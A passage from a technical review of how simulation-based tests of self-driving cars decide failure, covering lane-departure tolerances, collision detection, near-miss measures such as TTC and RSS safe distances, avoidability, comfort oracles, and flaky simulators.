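| Line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
| Largest lateral position | −0.70 | −0.07 | −0.64 | −0.47 |
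| Spread of lateral position | −0.60 | −0.06 | −0.37 | 0.38 |
| Spread of steering angle | −0.67 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| Mean steering angle | −0.55 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Mean lateral position did best overall. Assuming bell-curve distributions, its correlation with the ratings implies that, of two clips picked at random, the one with the lower mean has the better rating about 72% of the time. The mean can still hide a dangerous swing in a longer drive, as in the earlier example. A three-second swing takes up a fifth of a 15-second clip but only a twentieth of a one-minute drive, so it raises the clip's mean far more. A tester who wants to use the mean should therefore calculate it over short stretches of road.

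More steering went with worse ratings on the lake track and with better ratings on the jungle track, so the correlation for mean steering angle in the last column, which pools the tracks, is close to zero. On a closed track the average angle depends heavily on the bends, so a limit that worked on one track would probably be meaningless on another. The positive figure for the spread of lateral position may be a misprint for −0.38, since the correlation is negative on each individual track, although pooling different tracks can in principle reverse a sign.

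The jungle track, which has narrow curves and steep slopes, contributed only 21 clips, so correlations much weaker than 0.43 there could easily be due to chance. The strongest correlation on this track was −0.57, for the spread of braking.

The people rating the clips did not agree very well. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Nine questionnaires scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and the researchers excluded two that scored lower. Kappa understates agreement on ratings like these because it treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Still, the questionnaires had only about five raters on average, and some had three, so the average ratings are rough.

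Noise of that kind usually weakens a correlation, so the true relationship with lateral position may be stronger than −0.64. The choice of clips has the opposite effect, because half came from a good driver and half from a bad one, and mixing extremes tends to give stronger correlations than a set of similar cars would.

The bigger limitation is that the study tested only one network, trained to follow the centre of the road, in one simulator at speeds between 16 and 48 km/h. Top speed did not correlate significantly with the ratings on any track, but the simulator caps it, so this isn't evidence that people don't mind speeding. A car that cuts a bend slightly, as many people do, has a worse mean lateral position than one that stays near the centre, and the study provides little evidence on whether passengers would object.

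### Setting limits with a good driver and damaged copies

The ratings identify useful measures but provide no limits. Jahangirova and colleagues got their limits from the cars themselves:

1. Let a good model drive every section of the track, and record the measures.
2. Set the limit for each measure at the largest value the good model reached, so that it never fails. (For a measure that falls as driving gets worse, use the smallest value.)
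3. Let damaged copies of the model drive the same sections. A copy fails a section if it exceeds at least one limit.
4. If too many failures go undetected, allow the good model a few false alarms and tighten the limits accordingly.

They illustrate this with three measures and two sections of track:

| Driver and section | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, section 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
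| Good model, section 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Damaged copy, section 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Damaged copy, section 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Setting each limit at the good model's largest value gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The damaged copy exceeds the first and third limits in section 1, so it fails there, but it exceeds none in section 2. If the tester accepts a false alarm in section 2, only the good model's values in section 1 count, and the limits become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The damaged copy then fails both sections, but the good model also fails section 2. Accepting a false alarm in section 1 instead would lower the first limit to 0.4, and the damaged copy would still fail only section 1. Many sections and copies produce too many combinations to try by hand, so the researchers used a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions.

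For the real test, they left out crashes and line crossings, which already show that the driving is bad, and ranked the other measures by how much independent information each one adds. The spread of braking came first and the largest lateral position second. Mean lateral position came 22nd out of 23, even though it matched the ratings best. A measure ranks low if it mostly repeats what another one shows, so a low rank doesn't mean that the measure is bad.

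They made 50 damaged copies each of DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, one of the public steering networks that Ul Haq and colleagues tested. After removing every copy that crashed or crossed a line, they had 28 copies of DAVE-2 and 33 of Chauffeur. A line-crossing rule would have passed all of these. The researchers set the limits on DAVE-2 and then applied them unchanged to Chauffeur, on the 28 sections of the lake track. These are some of the results:

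| Number of measures | False alarms allowed for DAVE-2 | False alarms for Chauffeur | Damaged Chauffeurs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 1 of 33 |
| 2 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 2 of 33 |
| 2 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 16 of 33 |
| 2 | 3 of 28 | 2 of 28 | 33 of 33 |
| 4 | 0 of 28 | 7 of 28 | 33 of 33 |
| 4 | 1 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 2 of 33 |
| 7 | 0 of 28 | 11 of 28 | 33 of 33 |
| 7 | 1 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 24 of 33 |

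The limits transferred only partly to the second network, Chauffeur. With seven measures and limits set to allow no false alarms on DAVE-2, a healthy Chauffeur triggered an alarm in 39% of sections. Chauffeur drives differently from DAVE-2, and each added measure is another chance for a harmless difference to trigger an alarm.

Jahangirova and colleagues highlight the result with two measures, which caught every damaged copy with a false-alarm rate of 7%. This result looks better than it is because the first column counts copies and the second counts sections. A copy counts as caught if it sets off an alarm in at least one of the 28 sections. The undamaged Chauffeur set off alarms in two, so by the same standard it would count as damaged too. Only the rows without false alarms distinguish the original from its copies, and the best of those caught 24 of 33 copies, or 73%.

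With four measures, the number of cars caught fell from 33 to 2 when DAVE-2 was allowed one false alarm. This is also hard to explain, because allowing a false alarm should tighten the limits or leave them unchanged, and tighter limits cannot catch fewer cars. The solver may have returned limits that were acceptable for DAVE-2 but looser than necessary, which would show up only on another network. Anyone who reuses the method should check that each limit is the tightest one available.

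The method is still useful for regression testing, which checks whether a new version drives worse than the last. It is less suitable for deciding whether a car is safe. If the reference model drifts 1.2 metres off centre in its worst bend, a deviation of 1.2 metres counts as acceptable everywhere, including on straight roads.

### Out-of-lane rules in testing competitions

A series of annual competitions for test-generation tools has used a simpler rule, under which a run fails if more than a set share of the car is outside its lane. Entrants write programs that design flat, two-lane roads, and a car in the simulator BeamNG.tech tries to drive along each one in sunny weather without leaving the right-hand lane. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as still one of the most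 common ways to decide whether a simulated car drove safely.

The tolerance depended on the driver. In *SBST Tool Competition 2022*, Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues (2022) used 85% for BeamNG.AI, the simulator's built-in driver, which knows the shape of the whole road in advance and could drive at up to 70 km/h. They used 10% for a version of DAVE-2 limited to 35 km/h. In the example lane, these tolerances correspond to drifts of 2.4 metres and 1 metre. They explain that they made the rule more sensitive for DAVE-2 because the slower car is harder to force out of its lane.

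The next two competitions kept both tolerances and lowered DAVE-2's top speed to 25 km/h. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, and Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, report how many failures each tool found on average in a three-hour run. Some examples:

| Tool and year | Failures of BeamNG.AI | Failures of DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|
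| CRAG, 2023 | 43.3 | 6.0 |
| WOGAN, 2023 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| CRAG, 2024 | 41.2 | 16.8 |
| OptAngle, 2024 | 167.2 | 3.0 |

These figures don't show which driver keeps its lane better at the same speed, because BeamNG.AI was allowed to drive almost three times as fast as DAVE-2. A BeamNG.AI failure is also a far larger departure than a DAVE-2 failure, so a 10% tolerance for both could have raised BeamNG.AI's total but not lowered it.

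The rule is fair for ranking the tools, which was the purpose, in that all tools faced the same tolerance with the same driver. But the ranking depends on the setup. In 2024 OptAngle found four times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as CRAG did, while CRAG found more than five times as many failures of DAVE-2 as OptAngle. The organisers also used the mean lateral position and the spread of the steering angle, but only to sort failures into different kinds, so that a tool could not win by finding the same kind of failure repeatedly.

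Researchers who reuse the rule don't always state it consistently. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) gives the tolerance of the 2023 competition as 95%, whereas the organisers' report gives 85% and 10%. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) first requires at least 85% of the car to stay inside the lane, which allows 15% outside, but then gives the tolerance for its experiment as 30%. The drive that peaked at 1.2 metres, with 21% of the car outside, fails under the 15% limit but passes under the 30% limit. The number 0.85 is especially easy to misread. It allows a drift of 2.4 metres if it is the share of the car that may be outside the lane, but only 1.1 metres if it is the share that must stay inside.

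Sometimes the limit is chosen for reasons unrelated to driving. *SensoDat* (2024), a public dataset of 32,580 simulated runs, counts a run as a failure when half the car is outside its lane. It uses this limit to get a fairly even mix of passes (19,926) and failures (12,654). An even mix is sensible for training a program to tell the two apart, but the 39% failure rate then reflects the choice of limit as much as the quality of the driver.

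The choice of tolerance also affects later work that reuses the verdicts. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) used the recorded SensoDat verdicts to compare tools for selecting the tests most likely to fail. Of the tests chosen at random, 38% failed, compared with 80% of those chosen by the best tool, ITS4SDC. With a tolerance of 10%, more runs would have counted as failures and random selection would have scored higher, so 80% would have been a smaller improvement over it. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which presents ITS4SDC, gives the competition's settings as a tolerance of 50% and a top speed of 120 km/h. A developer whose car drives at 50 km/h and must keep its wheels inside the line can't assume that the tool would pick the right tests.

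NAVSIM is much stricter. The lane-keeping component in its second version penalises a car for being more than half a metre from the centre line for two seconds, except at intersections. In the example lane, such a car may still have 30 centimetres to spare, so the rule can penalise a car that never leaves its lane, such as the one in the first made-up drive, which stayed 0.6 metres left of centre throughout.

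Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, used this component to examine planners that developers had optimised for high benchmark scores. The original NAVSIM score does not include lane keeping. In seven comparisons between a planner and its optimised version, the original score rose every time, though in one case by too little to be statistically reliable, and lane keeping got worse in six. ReCogDrive-2B's original score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while its lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802. A rule about line crossings might have missed some of this decline, because a planner can drift half a metre off centre without touching a line. Such a drift leaves less room for the next error, but it may be harmless on a wide, empty road.

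### What a strict or loose limit does to the results

Suppose two cars drive the same set of test roads in the example lane, and the largest lateral position in each run follows a bell curve. This maximum averages 0.7 metres for car A, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and 0.9 metres for car B, with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres. Car A usually drives closer to the centre but is less consistent, which is a plausible pattern even though the figures are made up.

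| Limit | Runs failed by A | Runs failed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m (wheel on the line) | 37% | 75% |
| 1.05 m | 12% | 16% |
| 1.37 m (30% outside) | 1.3% | 0.09% |
| 1.75 m (half outside) | 0.02% | practically none |

With a strict limit, B looks twice as bad as A, and with a looser one it looks more than ten times as good. Both results are correct, because B touches the line more often but A is more likely to end up far outside its lane. If the line separates the car from oncoming traffic, the looser limits of 1.37 metres and more better reflect the danger, so B is the better car.

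The main drawback of a strict limit is that developers would have to review three quarters of B's runs. Most of these involve a wheel a few centimetres over the lane marking, so the rare serious departure would be hard to find among them. Improvement in the serious cases would also be harder to see, because minor ones dominate the count.

Testing against a loose limit takes more computing time because failures are rarer. At 1.75 metres, A fails about once in 4,300 runs, so a tester would need about 43,000 runs to see ten failures. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* reports that a single BeamNG.tech test takes 30 to 40 seconds, so those runs would take about 17 days of continuous simulation on one machine. Test generators are built partly to find failures faster, but they use roads designed to be difficult, so the resulting failure rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

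A small change in the limit can reclassify runs that lie close to it. In the two runs that gave Ul Haq and colleagues their only false alarms, the car had reached about 1.00 and 1.04 metres. Under the 10% rule, which gives a limit of 0.99 metres in the example lane, both would have counted as driving failures, and the model-level test would have had no false alarms. They argue that other reasonable limits would not change their findings. That is probably true of the many missed failures, but the exact number of false alarms depends much more on the limit chosen.

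A tester who has to pick one limit should base it on what is beyond the line. On a road with oncoming traffic, it is reasonable to record a failure when a wheel touches the line. In the example lane, 1.6 metres is a hard upper bound, since a larger drift would hit an oncoming car that is driving correctly. Next to a wide paved shoulder, a brief crossing of 20 centimetres may only need to be noted. Recording how long the car stayed outside the lane also helps, because a peak drift of 1.2 metres can come from a half-second wobble or from ten seconds of driving in the wrong place.

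A tester can also publish the car's largest lateral position in every run, along with the widths of the lane and the car, so that readers can apply a different limit without repeating the simulation. SensoDat includes the car's logged path for each of its 32,580 runs, so anyone who finds a limit of half a car too lenient can apply a stricter one.

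## Defining collisions, near misses and rule violations

Two reasonable ways of detecting contact in a simulator can produce very different collision counts, even though a collision seems easier to define than a lane departure because the car either touches something or it doesn't.

### One test method, two counts

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) presents MORLOT, a tool that learns to make a simulated self-driving car fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. MORLOT's actions are small changes to a running CARLA simulation, such as speeding up the vehicle in front, changing a pedestrian's direction or thickening the fog. TransFuser drove the car under test. In the original experiment, MORLOT made the car violate more of its requirements than a method that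 made random changes.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated this comparison. The car has six requirements, each with its own measured quantity:

| Requirement | Measured quantity | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| R1: keep the lane | Distance from the lane centre | Above a limit that marks the lane boundary |
| R2: do not hit the vehicle in front | Distance from that vehicle | Zero or less |
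| R3: do not hit the pedestrian | Distance from the pedestrian | Zero or less |
| R4: do not hit fixed objects, such as signs | Distance from the object | Zero or less |
| R5: finish the route in time | Distance from the destination at the end | Above zero |
| R6: obey traffic rules, such as red lights | None (the simulator reports violations) | Any report |

In the original code, Giamattei and colleagues found a switch, at first undocumented, that changes how the program detects violations. In one position, the simulator's sensors report collisions and lane crossings. In the other, the program relies on computed distances between objects. They ran the random method both ways, with 20 runs of four hours for each of three routes. These are the average numbers of violations per run:

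| Method | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, sensors on | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random, distances alone | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |

Nearly all of the difference between the two random rows comes from collisions. Added up over the three routes, the version with sensors recorded 11.15 collisions with the vehicle in front and 8.20 with the pedestrian, while the version without sensors recorded 0 and 1.85. Lane departures hardly changed (5.10 and 5.05). Traffic rule violations fell from 1.20 to 0, so the switch seems to have affected their detection too.

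In the logs, the computed distance was usually close to zero, but not zero, when a sensor registered a collision. Several things can cause this in a simulator. The physics software keeps solid bodies from overlapping, so the gap may never come out as exactly zero. A program that measures once per time step can also miss the moment of contact. At 20 steps a second and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by half a metre between measurements, and the vehicles may have bounced apart by the next one. If the program measures between the centres of two cars, the distance is still several metres when their bumpers meet.

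MORLOT did not have this problem, because its code set the distance to the limit whenever a sensor reported a violation. The distance-only results for the random method match those in the original paper, so the original comparison seems to have used the sensors only for MORLOT. The random method never violated more than two of the six requirements in a run without the sensors, but violated between two and four with them, as MORLOT did. The difference between the two methods was then not statistically significant on any route, so the reported advantage of learning had come from the definition of a collision.

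Giamattei and colleagues also explain why MORLOT learned so little. It stored a separate value for every combination of 19 variables, such as positions and speeds, and the same combination hardly ever recurred. Because the reward for getting close to fixed objects was high, it also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit them, which never happened in any of these runs.

### Which contacts count, and how many times

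Even with a working detector, testers must decide which objects count in a collision. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveFuzz, a tool that keeps varying driving scenarios until the car misbehaves. DriveFuzz counts contact with any object as a collision. The paper compares it with AV-Fuzzer, an earlier tool that counts only collisions between vehicles. A car that hits a lamp post would therefore fail with DriveFuzz but pass with AV-Fuzzer.

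One accident can also produce many records. A car that scrapes along a barrier for two seconds could set off 40 contact reports in a simulator that checks 20 times a second. DriveFuzz avoids this by ending the run at the first violation, so it misses any failures that would have followed. *SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lets every run continue to its end and then groups similar violations automatically. For collisions, it compares eight features at the moment of first contact and counts similar collisions as one: the ego vehicle's place, speed and heading, the side of the impact, and the other object's type, size, speed and heading. Grouping helps show how many different problems a car has, but it removes the information about how often each one occurs.

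An accident may also violate several requirements. On the left-turn route, Giamattei and colleagues noticed that collisions with the vehicle in front usually occurred together with a lane departure, so a single accident could add two violations to the total.

A count of collisions also doesn't show how hard each impact was. In three of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the car still hit the woman, but at less than 10 mph. A yes-or-no definition counts those three the same as the real impact at 39 mph, in which the car had at least 15 times as much kinetic energy. To tell such impacts apart later, a tester needs to record the relative speed at contact and what the car hit.

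### Near-miss measures

Distance alone is a poor measure of danger. Giamattei and colleagues then trained a better learner, a neural network, only to cause collisions with the vehicle in front. Its reward at each step was 1 divided by the distance between the two vehicles, with a very large bonus for a collision. It caused about twice as many collisions as the random method on the straight and right-turn routes. On the left-turn route it learned to keep the vehicles close together but caused fewer collisions than the random method.

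Most near-miss measures therefore include speed. The best known is time to collision (TTC), which *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) credits to Hayward (1972). It is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car behind another,

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂)

where d is the gap between them, v₁ the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. If the car behind is not the faster one, the TTC is infinite.

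TTC doesn't show how hard the car must brake. If the car in front keeps its speed, the constant braking that just avoids contact is

b = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d)

This is the same as (v₁ − v₂) / (2 · TTC), so for a given TTC, twice the closing speed requires twice the braking. Here are two cars approaching a stationary obstacle:

| Gap | Speed | TTC | Braking needed now | Braking needed if the car waits one second |
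|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 2 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

A limit on time to collision (TTC) classifies both cars the same way. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the slower car can still stop, but the faster one hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h even if it brakes at once. If it brakes a second later, the faster car needs more deceleration to stop in time than most cars can manage on a dry road. *PRISMA* (2023) makes the general point that required braking indicates little about risk unless it is compared with the braking the car can achieve.

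TTC is less useful at junctions, because small changes in speed or direction decide whether the predicted paths meet. Post-encroachment time (t₂ − t₁ in the earlier example) works better there because it uses what actually happened. If a car clears the shared patch of road 0.8 seconds before a cyclist enters it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, even if the TTC was infinite throughout. But if the cyclist brakes hard and stops just short of the patch, there is no t₂, so post-encroachment time is undefined for an encounter that may have been more dangerous.

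These formulas apply to a moment or a single pass, so a tester must also decide how to summarise a whole run. The usual choice is the lowest TTC. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) describes two alternatives, the total time that TTC spends below a limit and the same total weighted by how far below the limit it is. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, a car that spends three seconds at a TTC of 1.4 seconds scores 3 on the unweighted measure and 0.3 on the weighted one. A car that spends one second at a TTC of 0.5 seconds scores 1 on both, so it looks better than the first car on the unweighted measure but worse on the weighted one.

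### The safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car that follows another at the same speed has an infinite TTC and needs no braking, even if the gap is one metre. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye researchers proposed in 2017, covers this case by asking what would happen if the car in front suddenly braked. The car behind must keep at least this distance:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

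(or zero, if the result is negative). During the response time ρ, the car behind may accelerate at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b₁, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most b₂. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b₁ at 4 m/s² and b₂ at 8 m/s² (values chosen for illustration). The safe distance is

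10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m

If the tester assumes that the car behind will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 22 metres. A car following at 30 metres therefore violates the rule if the assumed braking is 4 m/s² but satisfies it at 6 m/s², so a report that a car "violated RSS" means little without the parameters.

RSS also has rules for sideways distances and for blame. If another driver cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the car behind is not to blame as long as it responds in time and brakes at b₁ or harder until the distance is safe again. A tester who counts every moment below the safe distance as a failure ignores the blame rules and will fail cars because other drivers cut in.

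### Do near misses predict crashes?

All these measures depend on assumptions about how people and vehicles will move. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* notes that these assumptions, rather than data on actual collisions, mainly determine the scores.

Limits for time to collision (TTC) vary. *AgentDrive* (2026) classes a run as unsafe if TTC falls below 0.5 seconds and as a near miss below 1 second, and describes these values as consistent with established standards. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) states that there is no consensus on what a TTC between 1 and 2.5 seconds means, and that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. According to the same paper, near-miss measures are reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

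The *AgentDrive* formula also calculates the gap as the difference between the two vehicles' positions. If those positions are the vehicles' centres, the formula still gives a gap of 4.5 metres when two 4.5-metre-long cars touch end to end. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that gap gives a TTC of 0.45 seconds, so a limit of 0.5 seconds would flag the run only about 0.05 seconds before the crash.

Some of the largest studies comparing near misses with crashes use hard braking as the measure of near misses. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. Roads with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile driven, even after the study accounted for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. The link was statistically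 significant in both states but much stronger in Virginia (coefficient 0.23) than in California (0.02). If the model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking corresponds to about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. *Evaluating harsh braking events as a surrogate measure* also found that each additional event on a stretch of road was associated with about 1% more expected crashes.

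This is good evidence that hard braking can help identify dangerous roads, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular car is dangerous. A short stretch where two busy motorways merge produces both hard braking and crashes, whoever is driving. The studies don't show that a car that brakes hard more often than others on the same road is more likely to crash, and in a given encounter hard braking may prevent a crash. Li, Shahane and colleagues cite two conditions that earlier researchers set for using near-crashes in place of crashes: the two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. The road data are mainly relevant to the second condition.

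A link found for hard braking does not automatically extend to TTC or RSS distances. A simulated car may also have near misses for reasons that don't apply to human drivers.

### Who was at fault, and could the car have avoided it?

The collisions that Giamattei and colleagues traced often began with another vehicle. The vehicle in front hit an obstacle and stopped with its tail in the lane of the car under test, which then drove into it. If only the road user who started the conflict is judged to have failed, the car under test passes, even though it hit a stationary vehicle that a careful driver would often avoid.

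Testers have drawn this line in different places:

- MORLOT's developers restricted how other road users could move, to rule out trivial failures such as a pedestrian running into the car.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, record only collisions that the ego vehicle caused.
- Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2021), in *ViSTA*, excuse a collision only if it was unavoidable and the ego vehicle's own actions did not cause it. Experts make the final decision.
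- Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, deliberately test conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action.

Waymo's approach makes sense for a car without a driver, since nobody else can take the evasive action. A rule that excluded every conflict started by other road users would also leave out most of the situations emergency braking is meant to handle.

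DriveFuzz counts collisions as violations regardless of fault. To check its collision detector, Kim and colleagues made another vehicle drive into the back of the ego vehicle in 100 scenarios, and the tool correctly detected every collision and recorded a violation each time. But a car hit from behind while waiting at a red light has not necessarily done anything wrong. Kim and colleagues also classify as a bug the failure of both driving systems they tested to try to escape from vehicles approaching from behind. That classification is reasonable if the road ahead is empty, but not if the car is in a queue and has no room to move away.

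Avoidability also needs a definition, because whether a collision was avoidable depends on what the car could have done differently and from what moment. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h past a row of parked vans, and a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. The car reacts after half a second, brakes at 6.5 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. With that reaction time and braking, it could not have stopped in time from 50 km/h, but it would have stopped within 10 metres from 30 km/h.

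*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini et al., 2020) defines a collision as avoidable if another configuration of the same driving system would avoid it. In the study, the configurable part was an industrial partner's path planner. For example, a collision beside parked vans is avoidable if one of the planner's settings would prevent it by slowing the car down. Developers can apply this definition without expert judgement about driving, and they learn of a setting that would have worked. However, a collision counts as unavoidable if the planner is so poor that none of its settings would help.

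Calò and colleagues compared two ways to search for avoidable collisions. The sequential method finds a collision first and then looks for a configuration that avoids it. The combined method looks for both at once. It found more avoidable collisions, and found some even when the sequential method found none. A search that looks only for collisions tends to find very severe ones, which no configuration can prevent.

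Another option is to settle the question before the run. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, calculate starting positions and speeds from which at least one safe way of driving exists, given how hard the vehicle can brake and accelerate. Any accident then indicates a fault in the driving system, as long as the other vehicles obey the traffic rules. They found accidents and rule violations this way in four open-source driving systems. The method works only for situations simple enough to calculate, and it leaves out the reckless drivers that Waymo's tests include.

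Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, decide afterwards with a simple formula. They look at the last two seconds before impact. The collision was avoidable if, at any instant in that period, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead was greater than

v² / (2 · 6.5) + 1.5

with v in m/s and the result in metres. At 20 m/s the car needs about 32 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time, and the words "at any instant" make it generous. In the example with the vans, the pedestrian steps out about 1.2 seconds before impact. Two seconds before impact the lane was still clear, so the collision counts as avoidable, although the car had nothing to brake for yet.

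Ghazal and colleagues describe their parameters as heuristic and the result as weak evidence of a flaw that developers could correct. On average, about 60% of the collisions their tool produced were avoidable under this rule, but the share was 40% in one set-up and 80% in another where the car chose its speed differently. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that more than 90% of its generated accidents were avoidable by an ideal system that acted about two seconds before the collision. The difference between 60% and 90% does not show which tool finds more useful collisions, because the two studies define avoidable differently.

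### Traffic rules and comfort

A car can break the law or make its passengers sick without hitting anything. The scenoRITA tool checks for this with five oracles, whose limits largely follow the grading rules used by the developers of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system:

| Oracle | The car fails if |
|---|---|
| Collision | the shortest distance between its outline and another object's is zero |
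| Speeding | it exceeds the speed limit by more than 8 km/h |
| Unsafe lane change | it spends more than 5 seconds on the line between two lanes |
| Fast acceleration | it accelerates at more than 4 m/s² |
| Hard braking | it brakes at more than 4 m/s² |

The collision oracle uses a computed distance, the method that missed most collisions in MORLOT's simulation. Measuring between outlines instead of centres removes one source of error, but whether the distance ever reaches zero still depends on the simulator. Anyone who reuses the rule in another simulator should first stage a few crashes and check that it records them.

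The speeding tolerance of 8 km/h allows for the danger of keeping to the limit when everyone else drives faster, but the same margin matters more beside a school than on a motorway. The 5-second limit for lane changes is based on an average duration for the manoeuvre. A vehicle is on the line for only part of a lane change, so the limit lets it stay there longer than an average lane change requires.

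The comfort limit on braking can conflict with safety. Of the two cars with a TTC of 2 seconds, the one doing 20 m/s has to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time. Braking that hard violates the comfort limit, but braking more gently causes a collision. Almanee and colleagues give an example of a run with two recorded violations, a collision and hard braking. If the car had braked gently, it would have hit the obstacle faster but had only one violation. A comfort oracle therefore needs an exception for emergencies, or its results should be kept separate from the safety results.

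DriveFuzz's oracles record collisions, infractions (speeding, leaving the lane and running red lights) and standing still for more than 60 seconds without a good reason. Braking harder than 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity, or 5.9 m/s², only lowers a driving-quality score, which the tool uses to choose the next scenario. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² fails under scenoRITA's rules but loses no points under DriveFuzz's.

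Traffic rules also need exceptions. Kim and colleagues mention a car that crosses a yellow line to avoid a vehicle blocking the road, which breaks the rule but is harmless in that situation. They let users adjust the oracles for this reason. The requirement to reach the destination in time has a similar flaw, since a car that waits at a blocked road fails it.

### Collisions alone, or finer measures?

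The best argument for counting only collisions is that they are the harm itself. A tester who records contact, impact speed and avoidability doesn't have to assume that a time to collision of 1 second is dangerous or that an acceleration of 4 m/s² is uncomfortable. Developers also find it harder to dismiss a collision as an artefact of the chosen limit.

However, a definition that counts only collisions misses some real faults. Of the 33 new bugs listed by Kim and colleagues, 25 caused a collision in at least one scenario. Of the eight that never did, two were in the simulator and six were in the driving systems. For instance, one system treated stop signs as red lights and waited indefinitely for green, and another mistook the flat road at the bottom of a steep hill for an obstacle and would not continue.

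Collisions are also rare in a good system, so progress is hard to see. Suppose one version of a car collides in one run in 1,000 and the next version in one run in 2,000. After 1,000 runs of each, a tester can expect one collision or none from either. If runs that require braking above 5 m/s² also fall from one in 50 to one in 100, the tester sees about 20 such runs with the first version and about 10 with the second, a difference that is easier to notice. The drop means the car is safer only if collisions decline along with these runs, which the tester would have to show for this car.

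Near-miss measures have stronger support as a way of finding collisions. Chen and colleagues first search for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other, then change those scenarios to produce crashes. On straight roads, their method found up to 12 types of collision in Apollo, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer and 10 for MOSAT. DriveFuzz found an average of 19 violations in six hours with its driving-quality score switched on and 10 without it, though the 19 came from only three bugs. Both tools used the finer measure only to choose what to test next, so a poor measure could waste simulation time, as MORLOT's did, but could not cause a safe run to be counted as a failure.

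Connected Places Catapult's *Implementing and evaluating safety metrics for CAVs* quotes the technical lead of a British government project on certifying self-driving cars, who considers collisions, and even time to collision (TTC), inadequate by themselves. That is right for a car that may refuse to move or ignore speed limits, but not every finer measure should have a pass-or-fail limit. An avoidable collision or running a red light without good reason can be enough to fail a test run. There is too little evidence for any particular TTC limit to justify failing a run on that basis, so it is better to report the lowest TTC, with the closing speed and the braking required at that moment.

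## Checking that a recorded failure is real

A simulated car can hit a cyclist in one run and miss the same cyclist in the next run of the same test. Another car may leave its lane only because the simulator models its tyres badly. Testers therefore check a recorded failure before they count it or ask a developer to fix it.

### Running the same test again

The simplest check is to repeat the run with nothing changed. This exposes failures caused by chance variations in timing inside the simulator. Programmers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others.

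Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common this is. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for the slowest one, TransFuser, and ran every test ten times. They also fixed the random seeds wherever the simulators allowed it. These are the shares of tests with mixed verdicts:

| Simulator and driver | Lane keeping | Distance to vehicles | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
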